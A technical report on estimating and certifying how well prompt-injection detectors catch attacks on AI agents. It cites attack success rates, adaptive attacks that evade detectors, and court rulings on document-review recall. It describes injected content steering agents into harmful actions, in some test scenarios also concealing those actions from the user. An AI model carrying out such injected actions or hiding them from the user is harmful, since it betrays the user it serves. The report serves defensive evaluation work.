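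An average of one injection passes in both cases, but when attempts are correlated, breaches are rarer and larger because either all 20 injections pass or none do. In its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, the AI company Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If an attacker found one text that the detector in the running example misses and placed it in 1,000 of the company's inputs, recall would fall from 80% to 80/1,100, or 7%.

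Attackers can also break the correlation by switching methods. Those who learn from each failure may do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first.

Published tests of whole agents clearly show correlation. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5 from Anthropic's September card. The last column is calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

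| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 9% |

The likely reason is that some test scenarios are much harder to break than others, so attackers soon break the easy ones and are left with the hard ones. This is only partly reassuring, because although Opus 4.5 resisted 95% of single attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts got through more than half the time.

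### Adaptive tests of detectors

The best evidence on detectors comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked twelve published defences. Against four injection detectors, it used a program that proposed an injection, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and tried again. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

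An attack counted in these figures only if it passed the detector and then worked on the agent, so the detector alone must have missed at least as many. Against this attacker, recall was below 10% for three of the detectors and at most 29% for PIGuard, but PIGuard caught about 74% of Liu's fixed AgentDojo attacks at a false alarm rate of 20%. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, though, because Nasr and colleagues counted the cases in which a long search eventually produced a working injection, while Liu counted single texts.

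The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearer for defences that change the agent instead of screening its inputs. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark with adaptive attacks. Against two defences based on prompting, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

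A developer's own adaptive test may understate how often a detector misses attacks designed to evade it. DataSentinel's developers had reported almost no misses against such attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed the detector, which is one of those in LongPIBench, in every case they tried. Secrecy helped a little with another detector, MELON. Their automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded on all of them.

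An adaptive test gives an upper limit on a detector's recall against a determined attacker, and a more skilful tester may lower that limit. Confidence intervals don't account for this possibility, because they describe only the error from random sampling, and a stronger attack that nobody has written yet could not have been in the sample.

### Figures for whole agents

Most of the large studies measure how often an attack succeeds against an agent, so they don't give any detector's recall. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause,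 which is seldom true of real attackers.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Counting attempts with or without concealment, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, twice its headline rate. Many scenarios can also be breakable even when few attempts succeed. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

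The average also mixes skilled attackers with unskilled ones. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They then reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, and 2.5% of these worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports a 4.7% success rate against the same model for a benchmark of very strong attacks, so the three rates for this model range from 0.5% to 4.7%. Much of the difference presumably comes from the choice of attacks, though the scenarios and settings also varied.

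Later models do much better. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5.1 had no safeguard specific to injections, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

This test used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from its competitions. Anthropic reports results only for models that the participants had not targeted. The choice of attacks mattered here as well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September card, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, gives 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to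 or better than Opus 5 on every injection test.

OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that after this training, only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, worked on the version called Sol. Resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data is weak evidence of resistance to others. Indirect attacks, hidden in the material that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a rate of 2.87%, based on a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October report. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 44% of the time.

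Results also depend on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that the same attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment but often succeeded through a graphical interface. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an agent running Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. Some agents also resist attacks by accident. In the DTap tests, only 31% of injections succeeded against the open model OSS-120B, because its limited context caused it to overlook the injected text.

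One laboratory figure comes close to measuring what screening adds. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts through the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%, so they prevented only about a quarter of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred.

### Why estimate recall at all

Many real attackers don't try to adapt. A few dozen templates account for most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, so a detector that catches only those templates stops many attacks with little effort. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in breaking detectors but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic notes that it designed its adaptive tests to favor the attacker, who in practice wouldn't know the target system and would risk discovery with each attempt.

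A detector's recall on a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on its recall against an attacker who can choose any attack. If a detector catches only 40% of ordinary attacks, the team can therefore reject it without adaptive testing. The team can compare the remaining detectors on several sets of attacks, but the one with the highest recall on fixed attacks may be the easiest to evade.

Repeated estimates can reveal a decline in recall and help explain it. Suppose the detector's recall on a fixed, private set of planted injections stays at 80%, while its recall on real injections found by other means falls from 45 of 60 in one quarter to 27 of 60 in the next. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. Since the detector still catches the old attacks, the real attacks have probably changed, which is why any certificate of recall needs an expiry date.

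None of this justifies relying on the figure where a single successful attack would do great damage. An agent that can make large payments attracts the attackers most willing to spend weeks on a single text, and past traffic represents those attackers worst. If they succeed, the company may not find out until it has lost the money. For such an agent, the relevant figure is the detector's recall against an adaptive attacker, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest the company should assume it is low.

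### Limiting what the agent can do

Architectural defences try to limit the damage an injection can do even when nothing detects it. A well-built database program sends its commands separately from the text that users type, so the database never runs that text as a command. Language models don't separate the two, so the system around the model has to. In one approach, information-flow control, the system marks everything from an untrusted source, tracks what it influences, and refuses certain actions if it has influenced them. An email from a stranger could then affect a summary but never the recipient of a payment. Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than a classifier's judgement. If the rules and marks are correct, the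 guarantee covers even injections that nobody has thought of, and repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances. But it covers only the actions that the rules restrict, so an injection could still put a false statement into the summary. The rules also block legitimate work when the user wants the agent to act on what a stranger has written, such as paying a new supplier's invoice. Attackers can use any exception made for such work, so in those cases the company again needs a way to tell an injection from an honest request.

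## Certifying a recall target

An estimate of recall may be too high or too low. A certificate is a claim that recall is at least some target, made using a method that rarely certifies a detector whose recall is below that target. A company might need one before telling a customer or insurer that its detector catches 80% of injections.

A recall estimate of 80% isn't enough to certify that recall is at least 80%. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that if a document review stops when an unbiased estimate equals the target, it will fall short about half the time, assuming errors are equally likely in either direction. The usual remedy is to continue reviewing until the lower confidence bound on recall reaches the target.

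### Stopping at the first good estimate

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, study reviews in which software keeps re-ranking the unread documents and people read from the top until they decide to stop. Before the review starts, an expert reads a random sample of the collection and records which documents are relevant. If the sample contains ten relevant documents and the target is 50% recall, the common rule is to stop once the reviewers have come across five of them.

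Lewis and colleagues show that this rule falls short on average, using a collection in which every document is relevant, so recall is the share of the collection that the reviewers have read. The ten known documents lie at random places in the reading order and divide it into 11 gaps with the same average length. The reviewers stop at the fifth known document, after five gaps, so they read an average of 5/11 of the collection. Average recall is therefore 45.5%, below the estimated 50%. With r known documents in a large collection, stopping at the j-th gives an average recall of j/(r + 1), while the estimate is j/r.

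The recall estimate is biased upward because reviewers always stop just after finding a known document, when the estimate has just jumped. It would be unbiased at a stopping point chosen in advance. With a target of 80%, stopping after finding 40 of 50 known documents gives an average recall of 78.4%. The bias shrinks as the sample of known documents grows.

### Repeating a test until it passes

A larger error comes from a test called "accept on zero". A party reviews documents until it thinks it has finished, then samples the discard pile and accepts the review if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, it trains the software further on the sample, continues the review and tests again.

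Suppose that each test has a 5% chance of passing a review that is just short of the target. Over five independent tries, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

This is close to the worst case, because further review should raise recall, and a review with recall far below the target is much less likely to pass by luck. But the party can no longer claim 95% confidence.

A security team makes the same mistake if it retrains its detector after each failed test and reports only the pass, or if it tries 20 thresholds on one set of injections and reports only the best. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. At an error rate of 5%, a single detector has to catch 14 of 14 planted injections to show a recall of at least 80%. If the team wants to choose freely among 20 candidates, each has to pass at an error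 rate of 0.25%, which requires catching 27 of 27.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the general condition that the team must finalize the detector, or the list of candidates, before looking at the test labels. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about where the misses are. After a failure, the team can use the old labels to design a better detector, but certifying that detector requires either fresh labels or a plan for repeated testing made in advance.

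### The QBCB rule

Lewis and colleagues solve this by choosing a stricter stopping point before the review begins. Let t be the target recall and r the number of known relevant documents. The review fails if it stops before the point in the reading order where the reviewers have found a share t of all the relevant documents. Each known document is a random draw from the relevant ones, so it lies before that point with a probability of about t.

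If the reviewers stop at the j-th known document, they stop too early only if at least j of the r known documents lie before the point. The probability of this is at most

Σ (r choose k) t^k (1 − t)^(r−k), summing from k = j to r.

The rule takes the smallest j for which the sum is no more than 5%. Lewis and colleagues call it the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, or QBCB. For a target of 80%, finding all of 14 known documents is enough, because 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%, but 13 would be too few, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. The reviewers can check their progress as often as they like, since j doesn't depend on what they see.

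| Known relevant documents | Number to find | Share to find | Average recall on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 85% |

A larger sample of known relevant documents lets the review stop closer to the target. This can save a lot of reading, because the last relevant documents are usually far apart in the ranking. In one of Lewis and colleagues' simulated reviews, the longest of 100 runs took 14 times as much reviewing with 14 known documents as with 30. Some sample sizes are poor choices, such as 21, because the reviewers have to find all 21 known documents, while with 22 they can leave one unfound. A rule that allows no misses is also fragile, since a single document that the expert wrongly marked as relevant could keep the review going almost to the end of the ranking.

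### Setting a detector's threshold

Lewis and colleagues note that their rule can also choose a cutoff in a ranking produced by a text classifier. Applying it to planted injections is an inference from that remark. The team plants r injections in separate clean inputs and sets the threshold at the j-th highest score. The detector flags any input that scores at or above the threshold. With 50 planted injections, the threshold is the 45th-highest score. Each injection's score is the highest among the windows that contain planted text, so that false alarms elsewhere in the input don't count as catches.

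If the team repeated this procedure many times with new plants, at least 95% of the resulting thresholds would catch at least 80% of the injections in the population the plants came from. That population consists of the attacks listed by the team, in the proportions the team chose and placed in the kinds of input it chose. It doesn't include attacks adapted to the detector, and real attacks belong to it only if they resemble the plants.

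The guarantee applies to the mix of attack families as a whole, not to each family, and it requires the planted injections to be independent rather than near-copies of one attack. To extend the guarantee to untested families, the team can draw 50 families at random from a longer list and plant one injection from each.

The rule produces a threshold for any detector, however poor, but meeting the recall target may mean more false alarms. Suppose that in the running example the scores of clean and injected inputs follow bell curves of the same width, and that the present threshold gives a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. With 14 plants, the rule gives an average recall of 93%. At that recall the false alarm rate is 2.8%, which means 28,000 false alarms among a million inputs instead of 5,000. The number falls to about 13,000 with 50 plants and about 8,500 with 158. Planting more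 injections is therefore an easy way to reduce false alarms.

Planting more injections won't help if the detector confidently scores many attacks as harmless. If a quarter of the planted injections score no higher than an ordinary invoice, the rule will set the threshold that low, and the detector will flag much of what it reads. The team should then conclude that this detector can't meet the target.

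The team could in principle apply the rule to real injections, but it would need to find at least 14 of them by reading a random sample of all inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains an injection, the team would have to read about 140,000 inputs, slightly more than the 132,000 needed for an elusion sample.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, no method can require much less reading. Labels on flagged inputs alone can't put a useful upper limit on the number of misses. To rule out m or more misses, readers have to check a number of passed inputs roughly proportional to the total number passed divided by m, even if they choose each input based on what they have already found. The proof assumes that readers make no mistakes.

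### Guarantees that hold on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that costs fewer false alarms. Their method applies to any loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious, and a miss rate is one example. For n planted injections and a permitted miss rate α, it takes the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

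With 50 plants and a permitted miss rate of 20%, this rule allows nine misses, because 10/51 is 19.6%, so the threshold is the 41st-highest score. The table compares this threshold with the QBCB rule and with the naive choice, the 40th-highest score, at which the detector catches exactly 80% of the plants.

| Rule | Threshold | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 40th-highest score | 78.4% | 58% |
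| Conformal risk control | 41st-highest score | 80.4% | 44% |
| QBCB | 45th-highest score | 88.2% | 5% |

The conformal rule meets the target on average over many sets of plants, but a company uses only one threshold, which has a 44% chance of falling short. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation in a test on medical images, where they allowed the system to miss 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

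Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived the same binomial formula as the QBCB rule. Their method limits whichever type of error the user considers worse. They simulated 1,000 datasets and set a naive threshold on each, intended to keep that error below 5%. The error exceeded 5% about half the time, and cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

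The team can use the same methods to limit false alarms instead of misses. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for phishing by setting the threshold on messages known to be legitimate. But a detector has only one threshold, so if the team sets it to guarantee recall, the false alarm rate depends on how good the detector is. The team has to measure that rate on separate clean inputs.

All these methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm, where the assumption is easier to accept because fires, unlike attackers, don't adapt to evade detection.

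Two studies of prompt injection give direct evidence that a threshold may not carry over to new conditions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports on a system that checks the values an agent puts into its tool calls. A threshold set under one attack condition did not transfer reliably to another, where violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) fixed each detector's threshold on validation data and then tested the detector on several kinds of data. No type of model did best on all of them.

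### Detectors without a score

Some detectors return only a flag, so they have no threshold to set. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, study language models used as detectors and vary the system prompt, the instructions that tell the model what to block. They look for a prompt that lets through as many clean inputs as possible while keeping the upper bound on the miss rate below a chosen limit.

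Their first method, CPS, writes 20 prompts using training data and then tests them all on a separate certification set, with Clopper-Pearson bounds and a Bonferroni correction. The second, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to their certification results, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. CRISP avoids this by limiting what the search can learn:

1. It rejects a prompt immediately if the bound on the training data is already too high.
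2. Otherwise it compares the training bound with the one from the certification set. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded figure. Failures use up a budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the miss rate, at 90% confidence. CPS failed to certify any prompt in four of the 12 injection settings, while CRISP succeeded in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on held-out test data. This tests the statistics well but is weak evidence about new attacks, because the random split gave the test data the same mix of attacks as the certification set.

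The certificates also came with many false alarms. On a benchmark of injections hidden in outside material, CRISP's prompts for a 10% limit blocked 42% of clean inputs with GPT-4o-mini and 22% with GPT-5.4-mini. With a 30% limit, they still blocked 14% and 11%. In the running example, even 11% would mean about 110,000 false alarms.

### Planning for more than one test

A team that expects to test again can divide its 5% error allowance among the tests in advance, a method called error spending. It might allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If the detector catches every plant, showing a recall of 80% then takes 17 new plants in the first test, 20 in the second, 23 in the third, 26 in the fourth and 29 in the fifth. The team can retrain the detector between tests. The same plan requires far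 more reading with elusion samples, about 160,000 inputs for the first test alone.

Anytime-valid methods go further and let the team look at the result after every plant. In one simple version, the team keeps a running total that starts at 1. It multiplies the total by 1.125 for each injection that the detector catches and by 0.5 for each one it misses. If recall is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is

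0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,

and if recall is lower, the average is below 1. A total that doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore claim a recall above 80% as soon as the total reaches 20, however often it has looked. This takes at least 26 plants, compared with 14 in a single planned test, and each miss adds about six more catches to the requirement.

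This method suits a team that monitors one fixed detector as new plants arrive. Jawad and colleagues contrast it with their own approach, in which the test data stay fixed and the candidates keep changing.

### Thresholds in published evaluations

Published results often lack the information a certificate would need. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) identifies two common faults: developers tune a separate threshold for each test set, and they don't disclose the threshold or the false alarm rate at which they measured recall. Among the published results the paper collects for competing detectors, the figure most often missing is the false alarm rate, without which a high recall means little.

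Goehausen and Sousa tested their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, using one threshold for all of them. Recall was 95.4% at a false alarm rate of 1.0%. Lowering the threshold raised recall to 98.9% and the false alarm rate to 4.2%. In the running example, the extra 3.5 percentage points of recall would add about 32,000 false alarms.

Their results also show how much separate tuning can improve a score. On the BIPIA benchmark, Gate's F1 score was 80.2% with the common threshold and 91.9% with one tuned to that benchmark. On ILION-Bench, it rose from 74.6% to 83.6%. A company can't get this benefit in practice, because it doesn't know which benchmark its next input will resemble.

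Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the tuned comparisons are "double-dipping", because they choose the threshold and calculate the score on the same samples. They write that the headline figures don't have this problem, but they also describe choosing the 1% threshold by searching the same held-out predictions they then score. With one threshold and 12,111 samples, any bias is probably small.

The thresholds in *Confidently Wrong* are closer to real use because each one was chosen to flag 1% of one set of clean texts and then kept the same for every other test.

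Gate's 95% confidence intervals come from resampling the benchmark, so they don't account for new kinds of attack. Goehausen and Sousa also list long documents among the gaps in their tests, since the longest benchmark texts are typically about 8 kilobytes, which is roughly 2,000 tokens, or 2% of an input in the running example.

### What a certificate should contain

A certificate should give a reader enough detail to repeat the test and to recognise when the result no longer applies. Suppose that the company in the running example draws 50 attack families from a written list of 200, plants one injection from each, and lowers its threshold to the 45th-highest score. Over the next month, the detector screens a million new inputs. It catches 88 real injections, misses 12 and raises 13,000 false alarms. Reviewers then read 2,400 of the passed inputs and find no injections. The certificate might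 look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3.1, with 512-token windows starting every 256 tokens |
| Unit | One input, such as a document, web page or email thread, of up to 100,000 tokens |
| Population | The 1,000,000 inputs screened in September 2026, excluding calendar invitations, which agents read directly |
| Attack families | 50, drawn at random from a list of 200, with one plant from each in the company's own clean inputs |
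| Threshold | The score of the 45th-highest plant, fixed on 31 August 2026 |
| Labelling | Experts checked all flagged inputs; the reviewers of the passed inputs had recognised 225 of 300 planted injections |
| Counts | 45 of 50 plants caught; 88 real injections and 13,000 false alarms among the flagged inputs; no injections in 2,400 passed inputs |
| Bound for listed attacks | Recall of at least 80%, with 95% confidence |
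| Bound for real attacks in September | Recall above 5%, with 95% confidence, if reviewers recognise 75% of injections |
| Tests | One planned test, no earlier attempts |
| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026, expires 1 March 2027 |

The two bounds are far apart but don't conflict, because the first applies to the listed attacks and the second to real ones. The detector's true recall on the September inputs is 88%, and both bounds are correct. A company that published only the first would encourage readers to apply it to real attacks. Since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the confidence that both are right is at least 90%.

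The entry for earlier attempts matters because the other figures could look the same even if the company had failed four tests before this one.

Some changes should void the certificate before it expires, including retraining the detector, even on the same data. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds and tuned its threshold each time, getting 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. A threshold certified for one version could therefore be badly wrong for the next. If the detector is a hosted language model, an update by its provider has the same effect, and Jawad and colleagues list a change of model among the things that can invalidate their guarantee. A shift in the mix of attacks or users can also invalidate it.

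The company should also retest if it changes the window size or the software that extracts text from files, or if its agents start to read a new language or type of source. Raising the threshold voids the recall bound. If the company lowers the threshold, the bound still holds because the detector will flag everything it flagged before, but the false alarm count will be out of date.

The right expiry date depends on how quickly attackers change their methods, so no formula gives it. Renewing the planted part of the certificate takes only 50 new injections and a run of the detector. The company could do this every quarter, and bring the expiry date forward if the detector starts to miss more of the real injections that users or investigators report. Renewing the bound for real attacks would take another 12,000 hours of reading each time.

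## What courts have required of document reviews

A customer or insurer who doubts a certificate of recall may ask for the evidence behind it. American judges have ruled on similar requests for years, because one side in a lawsuit often suspects that the other's document review missed too much. Those rulings concern documents, so applying them to injection detectors is an inference.

### A reasonable search

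Judges settle most of these disputes under two federal rules, neither of which sets a minimum recall. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each disclosure, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it is complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge. Rule 26(b)(1) limits the other side's demands to what is proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake and each side's resources against the burden of the search.

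In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a random sample of the documents that a keyword search had not returned. The city was suing a drug maker over the price of a medicine. The two sides had agreed to search by keyword, but not on whether to check the remaining documents. The judge ordered the sample although nobody had shown that anything was wrong with the search. "Disclosure of documents need not be perfect", the court wrote, and the judge reasoned that every search misses some relevant documents and that a sample can show how many. The defendants objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it.

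The first opinion to accept that software could do much of the reviewing was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012). In it, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called computer-assisted review "an acceptable way to search for relevant ESI [electronically stored information] in appropriate cases". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery*, Judge Andrew Peck approved the software because the parties had agreed to use it, there was a vast amount to review, the alternatives were worse, the method kept costs in proportion, and the defendant had proposed a transparent process. In 2015 the same court described the right to use such software as "black letter law", according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

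A party can meet the legal standard even if its recall is poor. In *Dynamo Holdings*, a tax case, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and a taxpayer jointly designed a software review. The IRS disliked the results and asked the US Tax Court to order a keyword search instead. *Use of Predictive Coding was “Reasonable Inquiry”* (2016) reports that the court assumed recall was too low, as the IRS argued, but decided that this did not justify an order. Mondaq's *US Tax Court Gives Strong Boost to Computer Assisted Review* explains that the IRS objected only to the results, not the method, and that the court took this as a demand for perfection.

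Unlike a court, a security team cares more about how many attacks a detector misses than about how carefully the detector was chosen, because even a carefully chosen detector could miss half the attacks.

### United's misreported figures

*In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an antitrust case against several airlines in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, depended on a set of wrong figures. The court described an agreement between United Airlines and the passengers suing it. United would review its files with software and reach an estimated recall of at least 75%, aiming higher if it could do so with reasonable precision and effort. It would also have people read a random validation sample and give the passengers three counts from it: the relevant documents the software had found, the relevant ones it had missed, and the irrelevant ones it had marked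 as relevant.

On 27 April 2018, one business day before its deadline, United reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. These figures came from a control set, which Boehning and Toal (2018) describe in *‘Deficient TAR Process’ Leads to Discovery Extension* as a random sample of the documents the software had categorised. United also sent the counts from the validation sample, from which the passengers' lawyers calculated a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%.

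The two sides argued about the discrepancy from May until late July. United then said that it had misreported the control-set figures, and that the correct ones agreed with the validation sample. The passengers' lawyers now knew that only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents they had received, or 17%, were relevant.

The scale of the error follows from the reported rates. If the 600,000 relevant documents United produced were 97.4% of all the relevant ones, the collection contained about 616,000 relevant documents. Software with a recall of 85% and a precision of 58% would have produced about 900,000 documents, 524,000 of them relevant. United produced about 76,000 more relevant documents than that, and about 2.5 million more irrelevant ones.

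The passengers had 70 lawyers reading documents and asked for six more months. The court granted the extension and said it would consider no further ones. United argued that its opponents had pressed for high recall and "got what they bargained for", but the judge pointed out that the agreement also mentioned reasonable precision. The court considered only whether the passengers could have foreseen the problem, and didn't decide whether a precision of 17% was acceptable.

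United's recall was far above the agreed minimum, so a certificate giving only recall would have looked excellent. An injection detector can reach high recall the same way, by flagging a large share of its input. The agreement entitled the passengers to counts, so they noticed the error before they had read most of the documents. If they had received only the two percentages, they would have had to read a large part of the production to find it.

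### Two orders in one week

In July 2026, two judges in the Northern District of California considered document reviews done with generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accused LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn searched its employees' files with 25 search strings, then used an AI tool, Relativity aiR, to decide which results were relevant. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, note that the tool made the final decisions without a training set, while people checked samples from each category.

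The subscribers asked the court to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 1 July. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how an opponent searched its files. The party asking must show a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and "mere speculation" is not enough. The subscribers pointed only to the 204,444 documents that the tool would review, and the judge found that a number by itself proved nothing. LinkedIn had also complied with an earlier order, which required it to disclose only that it would use TAR.

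The subscribers also wanted the tool run on every file, because a relevant document that matched none of the 25 search strings would otherwise never reach it. Judge Beeler refused this too. Two of the 19 employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, and the subscribers had not shown that the strings were too narrow.

Six days later, Judge Robert Illman entered an order in *James v. Cerebras* that gave the requesting side much of what the LinkedIn subscribers had failed to get. The difference was that both parties had agreed to it. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, a party that reviews documents with AI must disclose:

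- the model, its version and where it runs;
- any filtering before the AI review, and the types of document that the AI does not read;
- every prompt, with later changes marked and disclosed within three business days;
- the method and size of the validation sample.

The sample of documents the AI excluded must have a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties also expect elusion not to exceed 3%. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes firmer wording from the order, that the rate "shall not exceed 3%".

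Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases and concludes that parties can obtain far more by agreement than a court will order over an opponent's objection.

### A limit that an idle detector would meet

A 3% limit on elusion is somewhat demanding in an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose 10% of a million documents are relevant and the party produces only relevant ones. At 3% elusion, the party has missed about 28,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, for a recall of 72%.

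But if fewer than 3% of the documents are relevant, a party can meet the limit without finding any of them. In the running example, a detector that flags nothing passes all one million inputs, 100 of which contain an injection. Its recall is zero and its elusion is

100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%,

which is 300 times lower than the limit.

The validation sample would not reveal this detector's low recall. A sample that meets the Cerebras terms has about 2,400 inputs, and 79% of the time it would contain no injections. It would exceed the 3% limit on elusion only if it contained at least 73 injections. To require 80% recall in the running example, the limit would have to be about 0.002%, which is 1,500 times stricter.

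The patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL came close to this. Deal Genius's elusion of 0.08% was far below 3%, but the round of searches being tested had produced only 54 documents, while an estimated 490 relevant ones remained in the discard pile. These figures alone put recall at about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 47%. Favro writes that parties may agree to stop searching when elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%, but may need to search further if the discard pile is large and relevant documents are rare.

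Judge Illman had handled a dispute over validation two years before the Cerebras order, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024). According to the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed about whether to validate a search by recall or elusion, and about how many documents to sample. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two points, which takes about 3,400 documents. OpenAI wanted 95% and five points, which takes 385. The judge imposed neither sample, but ordered each side to disclose its validation method and its "end-to-end recall", the share of all relevant documents in the collection that its whole process identified.

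End-to-end recall is a much better measure for an injection detector. A detector that flags nothing scores zero, and injections in inputs that skip the detector count as misses. But recall is hard to estimate when relevant items are rare, even if a court orders its disclosure. After sampling 2,400 passed inputs and finding no injections, the company could report only that recall was between 6% and 100%.

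### Who has to prove what

Under the LinkedIn ruling, the subscribers needed evidence that the review had missed relevant documents before they could obtain the elusion estimate. The most direct evidence was the sample, which LinkedIn had and they did not. If a review misses many relevant documents without other signs of failure, the party harmed may never be able to show it.

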